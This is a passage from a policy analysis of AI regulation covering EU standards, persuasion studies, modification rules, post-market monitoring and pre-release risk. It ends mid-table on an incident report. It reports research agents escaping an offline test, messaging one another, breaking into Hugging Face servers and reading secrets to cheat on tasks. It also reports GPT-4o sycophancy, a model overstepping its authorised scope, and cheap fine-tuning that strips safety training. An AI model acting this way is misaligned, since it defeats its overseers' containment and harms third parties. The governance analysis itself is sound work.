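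To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard could skip its final vote if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). All national members and stakeholders can still comment, but if a patients' group points out a missing requirement, the first version may come out without it, and authorities will presume that providers who follow that version comply.

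Publishing the remaining standards will not close the gap completely. CEN and CENELEC sent their draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to members for comment in May 2026, and public comments in Germany were open until 11 November. A summary by DIN, the German standards body, also titled *AI Risk Management*, says that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The supplier of the benefits assistant would therefore decide for itself how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, and would have to write that number down. A written number is still better than none, because a claimant's lawyer or a regulator can challenge it.

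The committee has a good reason to leave the level open, since one number probably wouldn't suit both an exam grader and a surgical robot. But this leaves the people who write the standards, and then the providers, to choose whose losses count. According to the European Commission, the committee includes experts from industry, society and academia. After questions about the mix of experts on the committee and its transparency rules, a complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

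One reply is that the duties exist with or without standards. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* ("The delay of the AI Act is a gift. Don't waste it"), a member of the drafting committee argues that standards are a useful tool for compliance but not the only one. The writer advises companies on the Act and so has some interest in their starting early, but the legal point is correct. Without a standard, though, a provider has to interpret words such as "appropriate" itself, and may not learn that it misinterpreted them until someone has been harmed as a result.

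### A danger missing from the list

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not meet the company's criteria for a tracked danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, did not list persuasion as a research category either. OpenAI said it would instead rely partly on its Model Spec.

OpenAI published this arrangement on 15 April. Ten days later it finished releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that violated the Model Spec. Flattering a user is different from manipulating an election, but the episode exposed a weakness in the arrangement. A model that reached a High threshold needed safeguards before release, while a principle in the Model Spec did not yet have a release test to enforce it.

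OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still has no tiers for manipulation. This is awkward because OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk partly by reviewing its tiers. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks that the European Code specifies. The published framework is a summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives to regulators may contain more.

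Experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four studies with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than random members of the public. It beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

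The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can produce. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it.

In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

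These results count against OpenAI's decision in one respect. If researchers can compare a model's persuasiveness with that of world-champion debaters, a developer could set a persuasion threshold and test for it. Current models would probably have crossed it already.

Other findings support OpenAI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Influence that fades does not look irremediable, and a shift of a few points on a survey is far less severe than thousands of deaths. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a political chatbot for that long. However, a conversation the week before an election only needs to influence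 someone until they vote.

Most worryingly, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the models than on their audiences. The missing requirement is that the model should not mislead people. A threshold for persuasive ability would not ensure this, because an honest fundraiser and a propagandist could be equally persuasive.

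The EU's lists of banned and high-risk uses can also omit a danger, so the Commission has to review them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission published a report in 2026 on whether the lists need updating.

### What a model can do and how it must behave

A capability threshold triggers safeguards when a model can do a particular thing, but it does not specify how the model itself must behave. Two models with identical test scores belong in the same tier even if one follows its instructions carefully and the other takes whatever shortcut it finds.

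GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026, illustrates the difference. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a fault in its conduct, and whether a model has it need not depend on how capable the model is.

"Reliably" also needs a number. Suppose an agent carries out 200 tasks a day and oversteps its authority in one task out of every thousand, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once in a day is:

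1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

An agent that oversteps the scope of its task once in a hundred tasks has about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no acceptable rate for this. Users also often leave part of the scope unstated. For example, someone who asks an agent to free up disk space does not usually list the files it must keep.

OpenAI did withhold the model, to its credit, so some requirement about the model's conduct must have applied. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment at some capability levels, and the European Code allows developers to include a model's tendencies in their risk tiers. Capability and conduct both matter, since an agent that oversteps does more damage if it can break into other computers. But outsiders can't read a standard of reliability that OpenAI applies in an internal review and argue about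 whether a model meets it, as they can with the definition of Critical cyber capability.

### An open duty to look for risks

The strongest legal reply to the argument is Article 9 of the AI Act. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not anyone has listed them. The provider must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. People who claim benefits are often ill, so the benefits supplier could hardly defend itself by saying its contract did not mention hospitals.

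In effect, the law states a general requirement that covers many unstated ones. This weakens the second premise considerably, at least for high-risk systems. But the provider still has to think of the risk. A team of software engineers might not foresee a claimant who cannot answer letters, though anyone who has worked in a benefits office would. The provider must then turn the risk into something it can test, since Article 9 requires testing against metrics defined in advance. The duty is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it gives users. It does not normally apply to a text-based companion chatbot.

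Consulting the people affected would help with the first of these difficulties. A welfare adviser, for example, could probably have described the hospital problem right away. The fundamental-rights assessment that Article 27 requires of public bodies must identify who the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. One of the Act's recitals suggests involving representatives of those groups, but the article does not require this.

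Consultation works best for problems that people have already met, and less well when a technology creates new uses. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a year earlier it had not seen people seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT nearly as much. The company had also, in a sense, consulted users through its trial, and they liked the flattering model. People can judge whether a reply pleases them more easily than whether months of such replies would be good for them.

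### Asking the model to follow intent

In the 29 October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tries to deal, while the model is working, with requirements that nobody stated. It does this by making faithfulness to human intent one of five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to understand what people want and value, and to use judgement when that understanding is incomplete.

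In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi discusses an example from the spec in which a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old email in the available context mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The model should ask the user first. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is a bad response, and so is adding an allergy note without asking, since this discloses private medical information to a restaurant. Nobody told the model to watch for allergies, but avoiding food that could seriously harm the user is plainly part of the task.

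An assistant that followed this approach might notice a hospital letter in a claimant's file and ask the caseworker to wait. This would improve on a fixed rule, and it could work for cases no tester had imagined.

The Model Spec acknowledges the opposite danger, that a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants may replace that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise what the person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. Users can also explicitly override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects.

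It also matters whose intent the model follows. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the company, developers who build on its models, and users. The housing claimant is none of these. If the authority actually wants to refuse every incomplete claim on the tenth day, the claimant has to rely on the separate value of minimising harm.

Inferred requirements are also hard to test. Zvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in difficult cases. According to CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, OpenAI cautions that current models do not yet fully reflect the document, so a regulator could not treat it as evidence of how a model behaves.

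### Judging the product after the harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. An injured person does not have to prove negligence and need not have bought the product.

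A court can therefore recognise a requirement that the manufacturer never wrote down. If a companion chatbot encouraged a user's eating disorder and the user became seriously ill, the company that released it could not escape liability by showing that the chatbot had passed every test. Where national law allows this defence, the company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult for a fault as well known as sycophancy. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to look for such requirements before release.

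The legal position in the United States was much less certain in 2022. Raji and colleagues found that defective software had never led to a product-liability verdict there, partly because courts had not settled whether software was a product.

The European directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. It does not cover the harm of a voter being misled by a chatbot. Claimants must also prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that damage, but a claimant cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties before those duties apply.

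The person who lost a flat because of an unanswered letter would probably get no compensation under the directive. Losing a tenancy is neither an injury nor damage to property, and the directive doesn't cover purely economic loss. Unless the eviction caused a recognised illness, the claimant would have to challenge the authority's decision under administrative law, which might require a lawyer that a homeless person can't afford.

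## Changes after assessment and release

Even a system that meets every requirement on the day of its release, including those nobody wrote down, may fail some of them a year later. Whether any rule then calls for a new assessment depends largely on what has changed:

| What changes | Example | Does a rule call for a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The population or the wider world | A disease becomes rarer, or lawmakers raise an income limit. | Generally not, though EU providers of high-risk systems must monitor performance. |
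| The use | An employer uses a tool meant for shop assistants' applications to rank managers. | In the EU, yes if a high-risk system's intended purpose changes. A wider use for the same purpose is a grey area. |
| The model or its instructions | A supplier installs a newer model or rewrites the text that tells it how to behave. | In the EU, yes for a high-risk system if the change was unplanned and affects compliance. Developers' policies look mainly for greater capability. |
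| The tools and memory around the model | A chatbot gains a browser, or an agent starts keeping notes on past cases. | In the EU, the same test applies as for the model. OpenAI's policy also covers significant new features. |
| The safeguards | A developer loosens a filter, or users share a way around it. | In the EU, possibly for a loosened filter on a high-risk system. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes. |

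### When only the patients change

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to screen patients for an infection. The tool has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of infected patients, and 95% specificity, so it correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged. The share of its alarms that are correct also depends on p, the proportion of patients who have the infection:

share correct = 0.90p ÷ (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

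For 10,000 patients, the results are:

| | 10% infected | 2% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 450 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 66.7% | 26.9% |
| Missed infections | 100 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The share of false alarms rises from one in three during an outbreak to nearly three in four afterwards, and nurses who keep finding healthy patients may stop responding. These figures are based on constant sensitivity and specificity, which is probably optimistic because later infections may be milder or less typical.

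Only the patients have changed, not the tool, so the EU AI Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, begins with "a change to an AI system". The product-safety approach that Kaminski and Selbst describe also treats an unmodified product as the same one that passed its assessment.

Something similar happened in 2020 in American hospitals, many of which used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues studied 24 hospitals in the weeks around their first Covid-19 cases. Patient numbers fell by 35% but sepsis alerts rose by 43%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April. The study counted alerts rather than correct diagnoses, and some of the extra alerts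 may have been justified, since many Covid-19 patients were seriously ill.

A slow decline in a model's accuracy is harder to notice. European heart surgeons long used a formula called EuroSCORE, based on operations in 1995, to predict a patient's risk of dying after surgery. Hickey and colleagues compared its predictions with results in England and Wales from 2001 to 2011. Patients' predicted risk rose over the decade while actual deaths fell, so the formula increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged its surgeons against the predictions would have seen them appear to improve every year. EuroSCORE is much simpler than a modern AI system, but any model that stays fixed while medicine improves has the same problem.

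A system's surroundings can also include other AI systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems, each from a different vendor. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, and uses that estimate to adjust how readily it raises an alarm. When the first vendor updates its model to be more accurate for elderly patients, the ward system starts to receive scores unlike those it was tested on. It may then perform worse even though its own vendor hasn't changed it.

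In Schnurr's example, the first vendor had planned the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. The Act therefore requires no new assessment of either system, and it is unclear who is responsible for the combination. Only the hospital can see all four systems, but it may not have the expertise to test them together.

### New instructions and faulty servers

Developers can change a product's behaviour without retraining its model. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people who tag it on the social network X. In July 2025, xAI changed the written instructions that the model receives with each request. According to the company's apology, the new instructions were not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the faulty instructions had been active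 for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

Two months earlier, somebody at xAI had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the chatbot had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. Either nobody reviewed the July change or the reviewers missed the danger.

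A capability threshold would not have caught the July change, because a few sentences about tone do not make a model better at biology or hacking. The AI Act's rules on modification would not normally apply either because, as Schnurr points out, general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with.

Claude's decline in August and September 2025 had a less visible cause. In a post-mortem that September, Anthropic described three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software that picks each next word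 drop the most likely one.

Users complained for weeks before Anthropic fully understood the problem. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults overlapped and affected different servers at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic introduced more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

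The harm in this case was mostly bad code and wasted time, but a similar fault could affect a safety filter or products that other companies build on Claude. If the housing-benefit assistant ran on an affected server, its supplier might notice only that more of the recommendations were wrong. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell one another about modifications. The supplier of a high-risk system could require notice in its contract with the model's developer, but the developer can't give notice of a fault it hasn't discovered.

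### What counts as a substantial modification

The provider of a high-risk system has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

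The wording leaves some doubt about how much evidence is needed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the article itself requires that the change does affect compliance. A cautious provider would follow the recital, because providers often can't tell whether an update affects compliance until they have tested the new version.

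Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the result is probably a substantial modification. The retailer would then take on the provider's duties. He considers several smaller changes more ambiguous:

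- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and its accuracy changes significantly.

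The retailer can make most of these changes freely if the vendor's initial assessment tested the tool for all jobs and the full range of settings. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the vendor but leaves its customers to deal with later changes. Schnurr describes the assessment's scope as a strategic choice for providers. A broad assessment is better only if the vendor actually tests the whole range, because listing a change in a document does not make it safe.

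A new assessment may take less work than it sounds. According to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr recommends as a model, a company does not have to repeat tests on anything the modification does not affect. He wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that are and are not substantial, as regulators already do for medical software. He also warns against a definition so broad that companies avoid improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, were among the supporters of the series in which his paper appeared. The concern is still reasonable, because a provider that must reassess its system after every security fix may put off the fixes.

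The opposite danger is that many small changes add up. Suppose the supplier of the benefits assistant updates it every month and treats a loss of less than half a percentage point in accuracy as routine. If each update costs 0.4 points, accuracy falls within a year from 97% to:

97 − (12 × 0.4) = 92.2%

With 100,000 claims a year, that means 7,800 wrong recommendations instead of 3,000, although no single update looked serious. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether small updates have together become substantial. It would be simpler to compare each new version with the one that passed the original assessment, rather than with last month's. The definition arguably supports this comparison already because it refers to the initial assessment, but it also refers to a single change.

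Companies often test an update by sending it to a random selection of users and comparing the results with those of the current version. It is also unclear whether such a trial counts as development work or as the release of a modified system. If it counts as a release, the provider of a high-risk system may need to complete a new assessment before the trial, even though the trial is one of the best ways to find out what the update does.

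The exemption for systems already on sale when the high-risk duties begin also covers later copies. According to the recitals to the European Union's Omnibus, the date the first unit went on sale determines whether later units of the same type and model are exempt. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to a private employer in 2032 without ever assessing it.

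This rule is defensible because a company should not have to withdraw a product that was legal when designed. But it also gives the company a reason to leave an old design alone, since an improvement that counts as significant brings the full set of duties. An unchanged tool remains exempt even if it slowly becomes less suitable as the labour market changes.

### Approving changes in advance

Some AI systems keep learning in use, so they cannot be reassessed after every change. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose the benefits assistant keeps notes on how caseworkers resolved earlier claims and uses those notes on new claims. The supplier could state in advance what the assistant may store and how far its recommendations may shift.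 If the assistant learned from the notes to refuse every incomplete claim from one district, that change would presumably be outside the limits.

American regulators have a more developed version of this idea. In 2022 Congress expressly authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The FDA's guidance on AI devices asks for three things:

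- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, including how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker can then update the device within the plan without asking the FDA again. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new submission.

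In a plan for the infection screening tool, its maker could propose requiring stronger evidence for an alarm when the infection becomes rare. Suppose this increases specificity to 99% but reduces sensitivity to 75%. With 200 infected patients among 10,000, the tool gives 150 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct rises from 26.9% to about 60%. But it now misses 50 infections rather than 20. Someone has to decide whether avoiding 392 false alarms is worth missing 30 more infections. With a plan, the maker has to decide this early, while a regulator can still object.

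The main difference from the EU is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. In Europe, an outside body assesses most medical AI, but providers carry out their own conformity assessments for nearly all Annex III uses other than biometrics. The supplier of the benefits assistant would therefore both write its plan for future changes and judge whether the plan was good enough. If the plan were vague, the supplier could use it to justify almost any update until a market authority examined it.

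Neither approach fully solves the problem of a tool that stays the same while the conditions around it change. An approved plan lets the maker adjust the alarm level when infections become rare, but the maker still has to notice the decline.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The Act deals with changes in the outside world mainly through post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could cover the hospital's four linked tools. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system too, and to tell the provider and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable,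 withdraw or recall it.

These duties could be much stronger against drift than the rules on modification, because they apply even if nobody has changed the system. Their strength will depend on the monitoring plan that each provider writes. Lawmakers told the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, but the European Union's Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. According to the recitals, this lets providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. Without a common minimum, authorities will find it harder to tell when a plan covers too little, although a hospital tool and an exam grader do need different plans.

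Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report once they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after they learn of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive cases.

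Incident reports work best for sudden failures with an obvious cause. If a nurse ignores a correct alarm after a month of false ones and the patient dies, the hospital may well record the death as human error. Nobody would report the month of false alarms, since none caused serious harm. The same is true of the benefits assistant, whose extra mistakes would be spread over thousands of claims. A regulator that received only incident reports might see a handful of unconnected cases.

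### Changes to general-purpose models

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure and the original has systemic risk, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead. The new provider's duties cover the modification rather than the whole model.

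Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 15.6 trillion tokens. To pass the limit, a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 more, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a large amount for most companies, uses less than 0.01% of the original computation.

The one-third guideline spares thousands of small firms from duties they could not realistically meet, and a large amount of further training probably indicates a large change in ability. But the amount of training is a poor measure of changes in safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid much of its safety training. The guideline would never apply to such a small modification. According to Schnurr, the underlying test is whether the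 modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle consider more than the amount of training.

The Code of Practice covers changes by the original developer and requires signatories to keep their model reports up to date. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI lists further training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents among the possible causes. This standard is broader than a capability threshold and could cover a new tool or a failed filter as well as a new model.

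OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It makes exceptions when the model's capabilities have not materially changed, when a more capable model is due in less than a month, and when the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The second exception makes sense for the company's testers, who would otherwise finish a report just as a better model came out, but customers may keep using the older model for years.

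### When developers test again

OpenAI holds that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because methods of elicitation and scaffolding keep improving. If they continue to improve after release, a model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it.

In the earlier example, the threshold was 60 and thorough testing showed that a determined outsider could get the model to 50 at most. If better scaffolding adds two points a month, the outsider reaches 60 five months later. The figures are invented, but they show why an old result cannot indefinitely rule out a model reaching a threshold. A six-monthly check would miss this if it looked only for changes to the model itself. OpenAI does promise to monitor new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the timing to the company.

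OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific about deliberate changes. OpenAI tests every frontier model before external release. It also tests agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use them. It retests a model when it changes the conditions of use so much that the existing reports no longer apply, for instance by publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding significant features. The framework also covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

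The last condition is partly circular, because OpenAI may not know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it has tested the update, though cheap automated tests can give a first indication. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. This exemption is sensible for biological weapons, since a small update rarely gives a weak model expert knowledge of virology. But it does not account for changes in how a model behaves, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

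Anthropic's policy once set numerical triggers for a comprehensive assessment. From October 2024, these were a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic now uses as an example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed staff to test frequently, to the detriment of more thorough tests and better methods.

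The current policy has no such number. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It also analyses a new model separately on release if it considers the model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. A regular schedule helps against drift because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. But Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, and the policy doesn't require new tests of older models for each report.

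Safeguards can change between reports too. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards its reports describe or to disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a filter the day after that date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. The company also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

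OpenAI's framework lets the company deliberately reduce its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Strict safeguards achieve less once criminals can use another model, but a model that OpenAI had originally judged safe enough would then run with weaker protection because of another company's release.

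### What monitoring costs and misses

Continuous monitoring would catch many changes that periodic assessments miss, but it is expensive when somebody has to work out the right answer by hand. To estimate the benefits assistant's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and an expected accuracy of 97%, the authority would need to recheck about this many claims:

1.96² × 0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,118

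If each case takes an experienced caseworker half an hour, one round takes about 560 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. Checking every quarter would need more than one full-time post, which a national authority can afford but a small charity with a similar tool cannot. Automatic checks on the incoming claims cost much less and could show, for example, that applicants' incomes had risen, but not whether the recommendations are right.

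Some mistakes also leave no record. When the tool flags a patient for infection, hospital staff examine the patient and soon learn whether the alarm was false. They may never test the patients it did not flag, so missed infections stay hidden unless somebody tests a random sample of those patients.

Even with good data, monitoring can miss a model's decline if it tracks the wrong measure. In the screening example, overall accuracy rose slightly as most of the alarms became false. Davis and colleagues found a similar problem in seven models that predicted kidney injury. They built the models from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and applied them unchanged to the next nine years of patients. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. Monitoring only the ranking would have missed this, and doctors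 who acted on the predicted percentages would have treated more and more patients unnecessarily.

The benefits authority could have the same difficulty. If one claimant in a hundred is in hospital, a sample of 1,118 claims will include about 11 from hospital patients. The assistant could wrongly refuse all 11 and reduce the measured accuracy by only about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. A separate sample of hospital patients' claims would quickly reveal the problem, but someone at the authority would first have to think of taking one.

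## Harm before release

Monitoring a model after release comes too late to catch harm it does during training or testing. Many legal duties begin only when a company releases a product or, in the EU's phrase, places it on the market. That timing works for lifts, because a prototype can hardly injure anyone outside the workshop, but an AI agent under test can harm strangers if its computer has any route to the internet.

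Some models are also never released. A developer may train one only to study it or to help build the next one, and a duty that starts at release never applies to it.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act still covers testing in real-world conditions, which means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident probably does not count as such a trial.

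Lawmakers had good reasons for these exclusions. A recital says the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Without Article 2(8), a student who trained a small model for a thesis might need a lawyer. But the same exclusion covers a company testing the world's most capable hacking model.

Interpretations of the AI Act differ on how early the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk begin. The Commission holds that they cover a model's whole life cycle, which its July 2025 guidelines define as starting with the first large training run. Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and the notification required by Article 52 can fall due before training ends. Huijts reads the Act more narrowly, arguing that it generally excludes internal research models and testing before release, so an incident in a test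 environment may not be covered. He thinks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would not help much either when the model is not part of a regulated platform or search engine.

The wording of Article 2(8) supports Huijts's reading, as does the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The two readings are partly compatible, because a company that eventually sells a model becomes its provider, and the Commission can then reasonably ask how it handled the risks during development. If the company never sells the model, it is hard to say who the provider is. The Commission's reading therefore works best for models that will be sold, and a developer that keeps its most dangerous model to itself may have the fewest duties.

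### Rules that reach inside the company

California's Senate Bill 53 covers a developer once it has begun to train a model above the compute threshold, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

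These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law sets no standard for how thorough the underlying assessments must be. The law also does not define internal use, so a developer could argue that a model being tested is not yet in use. That reading would exclude some of the times when a model is most dangerous.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's capability level determines when safeguards are required. A model at the High level needs them before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, which OpenAI says applies "irrespective of deployment plans". Waiting until deployment makes sense if the main danger at the High level is misuse by outsiders, who don't have access to the model before then, but it makes less sense for a model that might act without authorisation. OpenAI partly recognises this, because it also requires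 safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity.

The company's other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally, where a model might circumvent oversight. It does not specify which cases. Its definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from developing and storing models, but its assessments do not have to cover all such harm.

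### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI says was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was never meant for release.

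OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, on agents that were supposed to work offline and mostly alone. Instead, the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked outside systems in search of solutions to their tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that earlier training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. Many agents kept going after they had found the answers because they wrongly inferred that the grader required more. As a result, much of the attack did nothing for their scores.

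Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into an account on another service and into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected.

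The dates show how many chances there were to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. |
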